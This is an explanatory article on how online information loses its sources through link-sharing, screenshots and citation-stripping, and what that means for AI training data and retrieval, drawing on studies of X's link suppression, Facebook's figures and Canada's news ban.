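# How online information loses its sources, and what that does to AI training and retrieval

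## What provenance is and where AI systems rely on it

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who made it and how it changed. Online, the item may be a photograph, a paragraph, a dataset or a single claim. *PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing provenance, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing", and says people can use this information to judge quality, reliability and trustworthiness.

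AI developers also rely on this record when they choose training text, and chatbots that search the web use it to weigh pages against each other and credit them. But much of it disappears before any AI system reaches the material, often through ordinary sharing with no intent to deceive.

### The path of one news report

In an invented example, a local newspaper, the *Millbrook Courier*, reports on 4 March that 14 of 60 drinking taps in the town's schools gave water with more lead than the law allows. The web page includes the reporter's name, the date, a link to the water company's test results and a photograph of a tap. The photograph's file contains the photographer's name and the time it was taken. All of these are provenance signals, meaning anything a machine can read as evidence of origin.

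| Step | Signals that survive | Signals that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| A reader posts the link on a social network | The article's web address, usually its headline, the poster's name and the time of the post | The reporter's name, the article's date and the link to the test results, all now a click away; often the data inside the photograph's file |
| Someone posts a screenshot of that post | The poster's name, the headline and the time, as pixels in a picture | The working link |
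| A blogger who saw the screenshot retypes the claim, with no credit | Nothing that leads to the *Courier* | Everything except the claim |
| A web crawler copies the blog | The blog's address and the date of the crawl | Nothing more, since the *Courier* had already gone |
| A chatbot answers a question about Millbrook's water | The blog's address, if the chatbot looked the page up; nothing, if it answered from training | The blog's address, in the second case |

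In the linked post, the web address matters most because anyone who follows it can recover the rest. Platforms differ in how much they show alongside it. In *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026) shared the same tweet on Twitter and Facebook. Twitter showed a preview with the tweet's text and images, while Facebook showed little more than the base address. They think Facebook does this to discourage sharing across platforms, which is plausible, but comparing two previews cannot establish a motive.

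That friction is one reason people post screenshots instead, and Zaki and colleagues list others. A screenshot preserves a post that its author may delete. It lets a user set several posts side by side or circle a word, and it withholds views and likes from the original poster. But it captures only what is visible on the screen, so anyone who wants the original has to search for it. *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) describes how to extract the name, username, text and timestamp from the picture, then search the live web and web archives for a match. There may be no match. One screenshot that Zaki and colleagues discuss showed a fabricated tweet about the COVID-19 vaccine under the name of a Florida doctor, Natalia Solenkova, who suffered heavy online harassment.

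The blogger's step is citation-stripping, which means repeating a claim or passage without the link or credit that came with it. Technology does little to prevent this. Metadata is data stored with a file or document that describes it, such as its author, date or web address. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that metadata does not generally travel with raw text when people copy it from one document to another. A watermark, a machine-detectable pattern placed in the content itself, can survive copying. It might consist of tiny changes to an image's pixels or, in AI-generated text, a slight bias in the choice of words. The *Courier*'s reporter wrote the story by hand and added no watermark, and a blogger who rewords a claim would be unlikely to preserve one anyway.

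Not all metadata is provenance. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the size of an image as an example of metadata that has no bearing on where the image came from.

The information a web crawl keeps about a page depends on the file format. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose copies of the web have gone into many language models. Its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes the three main kinds of file it publishes. WARC files store the full record, including the page and the technical headers sent by the web server. WAT files hold links and other metadata. WET files hold the body text without HTML code or images, for users who need only text. In a WET sample that Common Crawl published, a short header above the text also gives the page's address and the time of the crawl.

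All three therefore keep the blog's address. If the crawler also visited the *Courier*, the full record and the links file would keep the link to the water company's results, but the text file would not. The text file would keep the reporter's name only if it appeared in the body text, and would leave out the screenshot because it is an image.

### Training and retrieval

Text can reach a chatbot's answer through training data or through input context, a distinction made in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026).

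Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The software gives the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation a little more probable. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer ends up with a set of weights but no index linking facts to pages. If the model can state that 14 taps failed in Millbrook, that ability is spread across the weights and may carry traces of several pages. Wührl and colleagues accordingly note that users cannot get a source for a particular statement that a model produces from memory. Researchers can search the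 training data afterwards for similar text, but finding it does not show that the model relied on it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question using documents fetched when someone asks it. The system turns the question into a search, picks out relevant passages from the web or a private collection, and gives them to the model with the question so it can use them in writing its answer. One practical benefit, according to NIST's glossary entry *RAG*, is that the operator can change what the system knows without retraining the model. The benefit for provenance is even larger, because the software has just fetched each passage from a known address and can pass that address along. The executive director of the US information standards body NISO writes in NISO's *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026) that base models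 are too complex and probabilistic to attribute specific facts, whereas retrieval systems can retain source information. However, Wührl and colleagues point out that the generated text may still misrepresent the page it draws on.

### What AI systems use provenance for

Developers use provenance to choose and filter training data. Before pretraining, they collect text from across the internet, delete duplicates, remove harmful material and try to balance topics and sources. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this curation can also reduce copyright and privacy violations. A web address helps with nearly all of this work, because a developer who knows where a page came from can look up its licence, drop a known spam site, or keep more of a trusted one. Origin also matters to developers who want to limit AI-written text and so avoid model collapse, the loss of quality and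 variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It is hard to say how far the leading companies do any of this, because disclosure about training data is limited and inconsistent, according to the same report.

Ranking retrieved documents is another use. A search component decides which pages the model sees, and the model then has to settle disagreements among them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated that last step. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products, identical except for one value (two dates of birth, say), and asked which value was right. With no sources attached, each model assigned some probability to answer A. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the shift:

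source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Both the sources and the facts were invented, so the models could not rely on anything they had learned about a real newspaper. Across 7,440 conflicts between tables, each presented in both orders, all 13 models shifted towards a table with a source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, the models overall favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts.

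Repetition changed that order. When the researchers showed the social media table twice under the same account name, all the models switched from preferring the government's version to preferring the repeated one, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Showing the table once under each of two account names produced a shift of about 34 points. But when both names appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government's version, and the shift was only about 6 points. The models were apparently influenced much more by seeing the text again than by the number of independent sources behind it. Most of them also preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced one.

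This effect matters for citation-stripping. If twenty blogs repeat the Millbrook figure incorrectly and without credit, a retrieval system could give the model twenty matching passages and only one from the *Courier*. But Schuster and colleagues' results may not carry over to this case, because they repeated identical tables rather than reworded summaries, and they tested models now a generation or more old, which had to pick an answer without step-by-step reasoning. They also reduced the effect by 79% in one small model by training it further and prompting it to consider credibility, so the effect is not a fixed property of language models.

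Real source names also influence models' choices. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examined language models acting as agents, which search and choose on a user's behalf, and found a clear lean for or against the source in 110 of 144 pairings of model and source. The median lean was 15 percentage points among those in favour and 18 among those against. All 12 models favoured Walmart. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that such leanings change with the task, for instance with the subject of the seminar reading a model is asked to recommend. These leanings can't help or hurt a page that has lost its publisher's name.

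Crediting sources in an answer is the use of provenance that readers see. A credit lets the user check the claim and helps the writer build a reputation. But if a chatbot finds the Millbrook figure on the blog and links to the blog, it has accurately credited the page it read, while the newspaper that did the reporting gets no credit. A citation also doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the statement next to it, or that the model relied on that page at all.

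### Provenance and truth

Provenance does not establish whether a claim is true. If the water company's laboratory had mixed up its samples and only 4 taps had failed, the *Courier*'s page would still have a real reporter, a real date and a real link to the company's results, but those results would be wrong. If the laboratory had made no mistake, the blogger's sentence would be true even though it has no provenance.

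A digital signature is a cryptographic stamp that ties data to a signer and exposes later tampering. According to NIST, it works like a notary, establishing that the signer attested to the metadata at a given time but not that the metadata is accurate. C2PA, an open technical standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, has the same limit by design. Its records show only whether provenance data is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a list of trusted signers, not whether it is "true" (C2PA, 2025). Even an accurate record can accompany a misleading post, as when somebody presents a genuine photograph of one flood as a picture of another.

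The type of source doesn't say much about credibility either. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly rank *Pravda* above Oppenheimer.

Provenance gives readers a way to check information. In the running example in W3C's primer, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She can follow the provenance record from the article to the chart, then to Derek, who compiled it for a chart-making company, and then to the regional totals he calculated and the government dataset behind them. She can look for the mistake at each stage. Without the record, she wouldn't know whom to ask about it.

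### How provenance goes missing

Sometimes provenance is missing because nobody recorded it. C2PA is opt-in, so a photograph from a camera without the feature starts with no signed history, and a publisher cannot reconstruct that history later.

In other cases the record existed and someone removed it. *C2PA Investigations* (2025) recounts how hard it was to find a single online photograph with its signed record intact, and blames social media and professional publishing software, both of which routinely strip metadata. This was only one person's search, but NIST also reports that platforms often strip metadata from files. Platforms have a legitimate reason to do so, since metadata can reveal where someone was and when, and *C2PA Investigations* acknowledges that stripping is arguably a good default on social networks. Citation-stripping partly fits this category. A blogger who repeats a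 claim without its citation has removed the credit, but the blog page never contained it, so a crawler can't recover it from that page.

Sometimes the record is present but nobody uses it. A developer can take the text from a crawl file and discard the web address in the header above it. A platform can receive a signed photograph and show its users no label, and an AI search tool can retrieve a page without citing it. These losses should be the easiest to repair, because the data already exists and only the software or the policy has to change.

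The three are hard to tell apart from the outside. A photograph with no metadata may come from a camera that wrote none or from a platform that deleted it. A reader who treated every picture without a signed record as suspect would reject nearly all the genuine ones.

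## How X and Facebook treat posts with links

Link suppression means a platform shows posts with outside links to fewer people, either under an explicit rule or as a by-product of how it ranks posts. It matters for provenance because people who believe links reduce their readership have a reason to leave them out. On X, formerly Twitter, posts with links tend to get less attention than posts without them. This was still true after the date when Elon Musk, the owner, says the platform stopped penalising links. How much of the gap is caused by the link itself is much less certain.

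### Views per follower on X

The largest study relies on view counts, which Twitter introduced in 2022. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, used two existing collections of posts. One has over 17 million posts about military aid to Ukraine, which people wrote between 22 November 2022 and 1 March 2023. The other has about 35 million posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Popular accounts get more views whatever they post, so the researchers adjusted for popularity with a measure they call the p-score:

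p-score = views of the post ÷ followers of its author

A post that gets 500 views from an account with 10,000 followers has a p-score of 0.05. After dropping replies, reposts and quotes, the researchers had 1.8 million original posts about Ukraine and 7.2 million about the election, which they sorted by the kind of link each contained.

| What the post links to | Median p-score, Ukraine | Median p-score, US election |
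|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| Other content on X | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| A website the researchers did not classify | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| A news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |

According to the paper's summary, median visibility was about eight times lower for posts with outside links in the Ukraine data and about four times lower in the election data. If X was suppressing links, it was suppressing good sources about as much as bad ones. In the Ukraine data, the median p-score stayed between 0.018 and 0.04 across news outlets rated from least to most factual by Media Bias/Fact Check. Posts linking to the most factual outlets did best in the election data, but there were only 3,230 of them.

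But this design cannot prove that X's ranking caused the gap, because it compares different posts by different people. Galeazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not inspect the algorithm to establish a causal link. In the election data, one account that stood out among the low scores averaged 38 posts a day, and 97.5% of its posts had links. The researchers suggest that X may further penalise very active accounts that post many links. But even if X treated every post alike, 38 posts a day would divide the same followers' attention, leaving less for each post. Dividing by follower count doesn't correct for this. It also introduces another problem, because two accounts with equal followings can differ greatly in how many of those followers still open the app.

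The statistical tests do little to identify the cause of the gap. Their p-values, below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, make chance an implausible explanation, but a difference in who posts links would produce equally small p-values in a sample of millions. The researchers also argue that the algorithm is a likelier cause than readers' interests because the gap appeared in both debates and for every type of website. Readers would have to dislike links of all kinds, on both subjects. That is possible, because a post that advertises an article may be duller than a joke or a provocation, whatever the subject.

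Posts that linked to other content on X had roughly half the median p-score of posts with no link in the election data, and less than half in the Ukraine data. There were few such posts (1,463 about Ukraine and 24,509 about the election), but since these links keep readers on the platform, the pattern suggests that something besides readers leaving X contributes to the gap.

### The same post with and without a link

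A better test has one person post the same words with and without a link. *How much does X suppress Substack links?* describes such a test, which the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran in late 2025. His post asked anyone who saw it to like it. He posted it with a link to the newsletter platform Substack and, five minutes later, without the link. Twelve hours later he posted a second pair in the opposite order, and twelve hours after that a third pair in the original order. Statisticians call this a crossover design, and it guards against mistaking the effect of being posted first for an effect of the link.

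Posts with the link got 24% fewer likes on average (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the link had no effect). They also got 23% fewer views, but view counts varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

The experiment was very small, with only three pairs of posts from one account. The order wasn't fully balanced, since the linked post went first in two of the three pairs. Likes may also understate the linked post's reach, because some people who saw it may have opened the link and never come back to like the post. In the other direction, one reader pointed out that followers who get a notification for every post would see both versions, which would hide part of the algorithm's effect. Substack may also be a special case, since PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites reports from 2023 that X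 delayed links to Substack, Facebook and Instagram by up to 4.5 seconds.

Still, Kucharski kept the account and wording the same and repeated the comparison, and the effect was far smaller than the eightfold gap in the large Ukraine study, which would mean about 87% fewer views. X may have treated links more harshly in 2023 than in late 2025, or most of the gap in the Ukraine data may have come from who posts links and what they write. A single test from late 2025 can't distinguish between these explanations.

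### Accounts that name a newspaper without linking to it

News publishers post links more than almost anyone, so they have the most to lose. In April 2026 Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, compared the 200 most recent posts from each of 18 accounts. Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026) quotes the method. Six accounts belonged to publishers with paywalls, such as the *New York Times*, and nine to publishers without, such as the BBC. The other three (Leading Report, unusual_whales and Globe Eye News) post breaking news that others have reported, without links, and are not publishers themselves.

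Owen measured engagement by adding up likes, comments and reposts. The traditional publishers posted many links and got little engagement, however many followers they had. Globe Eye News, with 866,000 followers, got far more engagement than the *New York Times*, with 53 million, according to *Analysis confirms links reduce engagement for news publishers on X/Twitter*, a summary of Owen (2026).

This comparison is weaker evidence about links than Kucharski's test, because the accounts differ in nearly every other way too. An account that posts only dramatic headlines would probably outperform a newspaper that also posts recipes, even if X treated posts with links like any others. Nieman Lab's *Do links hurt news publishers on Twitter?* (2026) itself acknowledges that many factors hold big publishers back.

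But it is good evidence of what does well on X. One Leading Report post reads: "BREAKING: Iran has halted direct talks with the US, per WSJ." This is partial citation-stripping, because the account credits the newspaper but leaves out the link. A reader can tell that the story supposedly came from the *Wall Street Journal*, but not which article it was, who wrote it, when it appeared, or whether the newspaper reported it at all. Software that traces posts to their sources through links would have no link to follow. The aggregator also collects likes for the story without sending readers to the newspaper.

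### How ranking can demote links without a rule

X published code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land, the code contains no rule against web addresses. The feed depends on a model called Phoenix, which estimates how likely a particular user is to take various actions on a particular post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(repost) × P(repost) + …

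Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Reports and blocks have negative weights.

A model like this could demote links even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a reader opens a link and the article fills the screen. The reader finishes the article and closes the app without going back to like or reply to the post. If many readers do this, the training data will contain many linked posts that people saw but did not like or reply to. Phoenix will then learn to predict fewer likes and replies for posts with links, so their scores will fall and X will show them to fewer people.

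X seems to have recognised the first part of this chain. In October 2025 it tested a version of its iPhone app that kept the like, reply and repost buttons visible while a linked page was open. O'Brien explains in *X is changing how it handles links* that a linked page normally covers the post when opened, and that this apparently leads fewer people to engage with the post.

The calculation below illustrates how large the effect could be. It uses invented probabilities and assumes that adding the link lowers each one by a quarter. The weights come from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), which copied them from code that X released in August 2026.

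| Action | Weight | Probability without a link | Probability with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 3% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.75% |
| Total score | | 0.050 | 0.0375 |

The linked post scores 25% lower. Its readers may have found it more useful, but the score doesn't count the visits it sent to the article.

Whether this describes X in January 2026 depends on what the model predicted at the time. codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* lists 18 probabilities and one continuous measure, which matches PPC Land's total of 19. They include clicks on the author's profile and on quoted posts, but not a separate prediction for opening an outside link. The model also had a general "click" prediction, and if that covered clicks on links, the model gave them some credit. PPC Land found nothing in the code that distinguishes clicks that leave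 X from clicks that stay.

X also left out the trained model, the training data and, in January, the weights. So the code shows that the mechanism is possible, but not whether it operates or how strong it is. Twitter's March 2023 release had the same problem. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains, models learn how to rank posts from past engagement, so the ranking isn't written in the code.

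*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that by August 2026 X's newer code made about sixty predictions, including whether a user would open a link. Opening a link has a weight of 0.2, less than half that of a like. In the example above, a 3% chance of opening the link would raise the linked post's score from 0.0375 to 0.0435, still 13% below the version without a link. The chance would have to reach 6.25% for the two scores to match. The low weight does not necessarily mean that X dislikes links, because according to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how often people take each action, and common actions need less of a boost.

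The largest positive weight, 20, is for copying the link to a post on X. Someone who shares that link passes on the post rather than the article it links to.

PPC Land's January article also includes the claim that posts with links get 94% fewer views. The figure comes from a single comparison. In October 2024 Jesse Colombo posted the same content with and without a link, and the version with the link got 3,670 views while the other got 65,400. One pair of posts can't separate the effect of the link from luck, and PPC Land uses this pair to explain code that X released 15 months later. The 94% should therefore not count as an estimate of what X does to links. When PPC Land (2026) returned to the subject in July, it left out Colombo's posts as the source and presented the 94% as a finding of its own analysis of the code.

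### Musk's statement that the penalty had ended

Many users post a claim and put its link in a reply, hoping to avoid a penalty on posts with links. On 28 July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Mark Zuckerberg that "you do not need to put the links in replies anymore". The investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalising posts with links. Elon Musk answered on 29 July, "We haven't for over a year," PPC Land reports. By that account, any penalty ended by about mid-2025. The available evidence comes from both before and after that date.

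| Evidence | Date of the posts | Compared with mid-2025 | Result for posts with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galeazzi and colleagues, Ukraine | November 2022 to March 2023 | Before | Median views per follower about 8 times lower |
| Galeazzi and colleagues, US election | 2024 | Before | Median views per follower about 4 times lower |
| Colombo's pair of posts | October 2024 | Before | 94% fewer views |
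| Kucharski | Late 2025 | After | 24% fewer likes |
| Nieman Lab | Up to April 2026 | After | Low engagement for publishers that post many links |

Buffer's *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* analysed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts, including data from just after the claimed change. As of August 2025, link posts had an engagement rate of 0% on regular accounts and about 0.28% on accounts that pay for X Premium. Buffer sells tools for scheduling social media posts. Its comparison has the same weakness as the larger academic study because it doesn't hold the author or the wording constant.

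The major academic result cannot refute Musk's claim because all its data are too old. Newer evidence suggests that links still put posts at a disadvantage after mid-2025, but it comes from only one very small experiment and two comparisons of posts that also differed in other ways.

Musk's answer could be true even if linked posts continued to do worse, depending on what "penalize" means. In 2024 he had acknowledged that posts with links got less reach, and described this as a by-product of an algorithm that rewards content for keeping people on the platform. If X never had an explicit rule against links, it had no rule to remove, and the by-product would continue until X changed the algorithm or people changed how they used links. Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, suggested in reply to Musk that indirect pressures on links might still exist. *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link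 Penalty Removed* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in 2025 Musk said a bare link with little context would still get weak distribution, while one with a strong description or image would do better.

*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 August X released a tool that shows users any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. But a low prediction from Phoenix is not a label, so a post with no labels could still rank poorly because of its link. X could settle the question fairly easily by showing random groups of users the same posts with and without links and publishing the results.

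People who still put links in replies may be hiding their sources for little benefit. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code multiplies a reply's score by 0.75, even for the author's followers, and keeps only the highest-scoring post when several from one thread qualify for a feed. A claim in the first post can therefore reach many people who never see the reply with its source. Anyone who copies or screenshots only the first post also loses the link.

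### Facebook's figures

Facebook's owner, Meta, publishes the share of views in the US feed that go to posts without an outside link. That share was 86.5% in the third quarter of 2021 and 97.9% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts it at 98.7% for the first quarter of 2026 and 98.9% for the second. The share going to posts with links therefore fell from 13.5% to 1.1% in under five years.

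Even 1.1% overstates how often people see a source, because five of the ten most widely viewed domains in the second quarter of 2026 belonged to Giphy, which hosts animated images. The top three were YouTube, GoFundMe and TikTok.

The share of views that go to posts with links can fall even if every linked post reaches as many people as before, so a falling share does not by itself show suppression. If a feed has 100 views, 10 of them of posts with links, and Facebook adds 100 views of recommended videos without links, the share drops from 10% to 5%, though Facebook hasn't demoted anything. Recommended posts from accounts that users don't follow made up 36.6% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and almost none of those posts had links.

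Recommendations probably can't explain most of the decline, however, based on a rough check of Meta's breakdown. Posts from friends, groups and followed pages made up 49.6% of views, and posts from those sources that contained links made up about 0.9%. Links therefore appeared in only about 1.8% of views of posts from sources users had chosen, still far below 13.5%. The share of posts with links also fell between the first and second quarters of 2026, even though the share of recommended posts fell.

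That leaves several possibilities. People may share fewer articles than they did in 2021, and publishers may post fewer links because fewer readers click them. Some publishers may put the link in a comment, where Meta's definition of a post with a link would probably miss it. Facebook may also rank links lower. Social Media Today says that Meta did this as it moved away from news, which is plausible, but the view shares can't confirm it. To measure suppression, researchers would need to know how many views a linked post gets compared with a similar post without a link from the same page. (Meta's removal of news in Canada, where screenshots have partly replaced links, is a separate matter, since these figures cover only the United States.)

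### Finding the source again

Software can sometimes identify a source that a post mentions but doesn't link to. The CheckThat! lab, a yearly set of competitions at the European conference CLEF, tested this in 2025. Teams received social media posts that each referred to a scientific paper without a link, and had to find the paper in a collection of research on COVID-19. The strongest systems gathered candidate papers that shared words or meaning with the post, then used another model to compare each one with the post more closely.

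For each post, the organisers scored a system by where the correct paper appeared in its list. First place earned 1 point, second place 1/2, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth place, and lower places earned nothing. The leading systems averaged a little under 0.7. An average of exactly 0.7 would mean that the correct paper came first for between 40% and 70% of posts, depending on where it ranked for the rest.

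That is impressive given how loosely people describe research online, and newer models would probably do better. A link is still much more reliable, because it identifies the right page every time until the page moves or disappears. The competition was also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the correct paper was always in the collection. A system trying to trace the post about Iran would have to search the whole web, where dozens of outlets may have repeated the story within an hour, many in nearly the same words as the *Wall Street Journal*.

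## Canada's news ban and the spread of screenshots

In August 2023, Meta went much further than showing links to fewer people and began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Members of some Facebook groups started posting screenshots of articles instead. Because the ban removed news links suddenly, researchers could compare posts from before and after it. On most platforms, people can post either a link or a screenshot, so it's hard to tell how often one replaces the other.

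### Why Meta blocked news

Meta was responding to the Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025). The law requires the largest platforms to bargain with Canadian news businesses over payment for making their work available. In a statement quoted in Nieman Lab's *Meta will remove legit news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada* (2023), Meta objected to the "incorrect premise that Meta benefits unfairly from news content". It removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada so that it would have nothing to bargain over.

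Under the block, no one in Canada can see posts from Canadian or foreign news outlets or share links to them. People in other countries see everything as before. Google instead agreed to pay Canadian news outlets $100 million a year in return for an exemption.

The ban was still in place in early December 2026. Politico reported in November that Meta and the government were close to a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) gives the reported terms. Meta would stop blocking news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective, the body that distributes Google's money. In return, the government would exempt Meta from the law. All of this comes from one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc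 Miller, refused to discuss it. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, quotes a Politico report that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. But on 2 December the union Unifor, in *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), was still urging Miller to reject any deal that didn't pay publishers fairly.

### What people posted instead

The main evidence on screenshots comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. For *When journalism is turned off*, Parker, Park and colleagues (2024) collected Facebook posts from 1 June to 31 December 2023. They date the start of the ban to 9 August. To look for screenshots, they downloaded all 45,033 images that members had shared in 60 groups, 40 about politics and 20 for local communities.

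They sorted the images with CLIP, a model that compares a picture with short written descriptions and picks the closest match. They ran it three times:

1. The first pass kept images related to Canadian news, politicians or current events. That left 31,361, or 70%.
2. The second kept only those that looked like screenshots of articles or headlines. That left 9,374, or 21% of the original set.
3. The third sorted these into seven categories, such as news, advertisements, posters and entertainment.

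Posts containing a screenshot of Canadian news rose from about 19 a week before the ban to an average of 68 a week afterwards. Other screenshots didn't increase in the same way, so a general rise in screenshots doesn't explain the change.

These averages work out to roughly 1,600 posts with news screenshots over the seven months. The third pass must have excluded most of the 9,374 images, unless many posts contained several. The result therefore depends a good deal on how well CLIP distinguishes news articles from advertisements and posters. Parker and colleagues found that skipping the second pass made the sorting much less accurate, but they don't give an error rate for the whole process.

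Over the same period, posts linking to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week. The share of lost links that screenshots replaced is then:

(68 − 19) ÷ 192 = 49 ÷ 192 ≈ 26%

This assumes that both numbers cover the same groups, and they may not. The images came from all 60 groups, but the figure of 192 appears in a discussion of the 40 political groups. Parker and colleagues left the community groups out of that part because most posts there had nothing to do with news, though they did see a similar but smaller trend in them. If some of the 49 extra screenshot posts came from community groups, the share for the political groups is lower than 26%, so about a quarter is probably the most that screenshots replaced. Some people also pasted the text of articles into their posts, which these counts miss.

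Even after the ban, screenshots made up less than 2% of posts in the 60 groups. The groups had 125,050 posts in seven months, or around 4,100 a week, and 68 a week were screenshots.

### Why engagement held steady

In the political groups, screenshots got about as many reactions in total after the ban as links had before it. Link posts fell by 192 a week, so there must have been at least that many before the ban, and there were at most 68 screenshot posts a week afterwards. The average screenshot therefore got nearly three times as many reactions as the average link had, and possibly more.

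Screenshots may have got more reactions because they showed the story to people who would never have opened the link. In Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada*, the lead author, Sara Parker, says that people often shared just the headline and a key paragraph, though some posted the entire article. But taking a screenshot is more work than pasting a link, so members may have bothered only for the biggest stories, which would have got more reactions in any format.

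The steady total also comes from a simple comparison of averages before and after the ban, so a change in the news that autumn could have affected it. Parker and colleagues used the Facebook pages of politicians, advocacy groups and commentators as a control group, and engagement there didn't noticeably change. They acknowledge that this is a poor control. Some people may have turned to these pages because the news was gone, while others may have lost interest in Facebook, and these effects could have cancelled out. Similar groups outside Canada would have been a better comparison, and the researchers planned to add some.

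The sample was also small, and the study focused on groups that had shared a lot of Canadian news before the ban. Members of a gardening group, for example, might not have bothered to post screenshots of news.

None of this engagement reached the publishers' own pages. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that a year into the ban, Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the ban, and 36% of Canadian users said they still came across news or news links on the two platforms. According to Parker, most of the screenshots came from large national outlets. A small paper like the *Millbrook Courier* would probably have lost its links and had few of its stories shared as screenshots.

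### How screenshots get past the block

Meta identifies news by where it comes from. Channel Zero's *Application of the local independent television station group* quotes Meta's explanation to the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator. Meta identifies the web domains, pages and accounts of news outlets, hides their posts from people in Canada and stops users from linking to their sites. A screenshot has no domain and comes from an ordinary user's account, so it gets past the block and readers can't trace it to its source.

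Checks for misinformation can fail in the same way. Parker and colleagues compared the links in 244 political groups with a list of domains known for misinformation. The share of links to those domains fell from 2.8% before the ban to 1.4% after it, but this measure would have missed screenshots of articles from the same sites.

Canada's regulator, the CRTC, may have to decide whether screenshots bring Meta back under the Online News Act. In February 2026, the owners of 15 local television stations asked it to make Meta bargain with them. *Local TV stations ask regulator to force Meta to pay* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that their evidence included screenshots and copied text. The Act treats news as available if "any portion of it" is reproduced, and the stations argue that photos, PDFs and pasted text all qualify. They also argue that the amount doesn't matter, because the Act sets no minimum.

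Meta answered that it has no duty to take part in bargaining, Karadeglija (2026) reports. When the CRTC had earlier asked what it was doing to comply, Meta described its blocks on outlets but didn't address screenshots. By 21 November, 290 days after the stations filed their request, the CRTC had still not ruled on it, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026). If the stations win, Meta would have to bargain or look for news inside pictures, which is much harder than matching a web address against a list.

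### What a screenshot keeps and loses

The table compares a link to a news article with a typical screenshot of the same article.

| | Link | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Included | Missing, unless the browser's address bar is in the picture |
| Headline, author, date and text | On the page, as text that software can read directly | Only the parts on the screen, as pixels |
| Corrections and edits | The current version, with a correction note if the publisher adds one | None made after the screenshot |
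| Replies or comments | On the page, if the site shows them | Only those on the screen |
| Links to documents and other sources | Working | Words that may look like links but lead nowhere |
| Metadata | The page's own, such as its author and publication date | At most, data about the screenshot, such as when someone took it |

A screenshot of a photograph is also a new file, so it lacks any signed record that a camera attached to the original.

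Text recognition can recover some of the information still visible in a screenshot. *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* tested a script on 75 screenshots of tweets. The script converted each picture to text with Tesseract, a free text-recognition program, then looked for dates in the formats Twitter uses and for usernames (an @ sign followed by 4 to 15 characters). It ignored any date or name on a line with ordinary English words, because such a line was probably part of the message. It used the remaining names and dates to work out how many posts the picture contained and who wrote each one.

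For about 73% of the screenshots, the script matched every post in the picture with the right author, time and text. It did best on pictures of a single tweet. The most common cause of mistakes in sorting the screenshots was text that Tesseract misread. Some information was also missing from the pictures themselves. In a screenshot of an exchange between Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, two replies were marked only "5m" and "3m", meaning minutes ago, so the script couldn't date either one.

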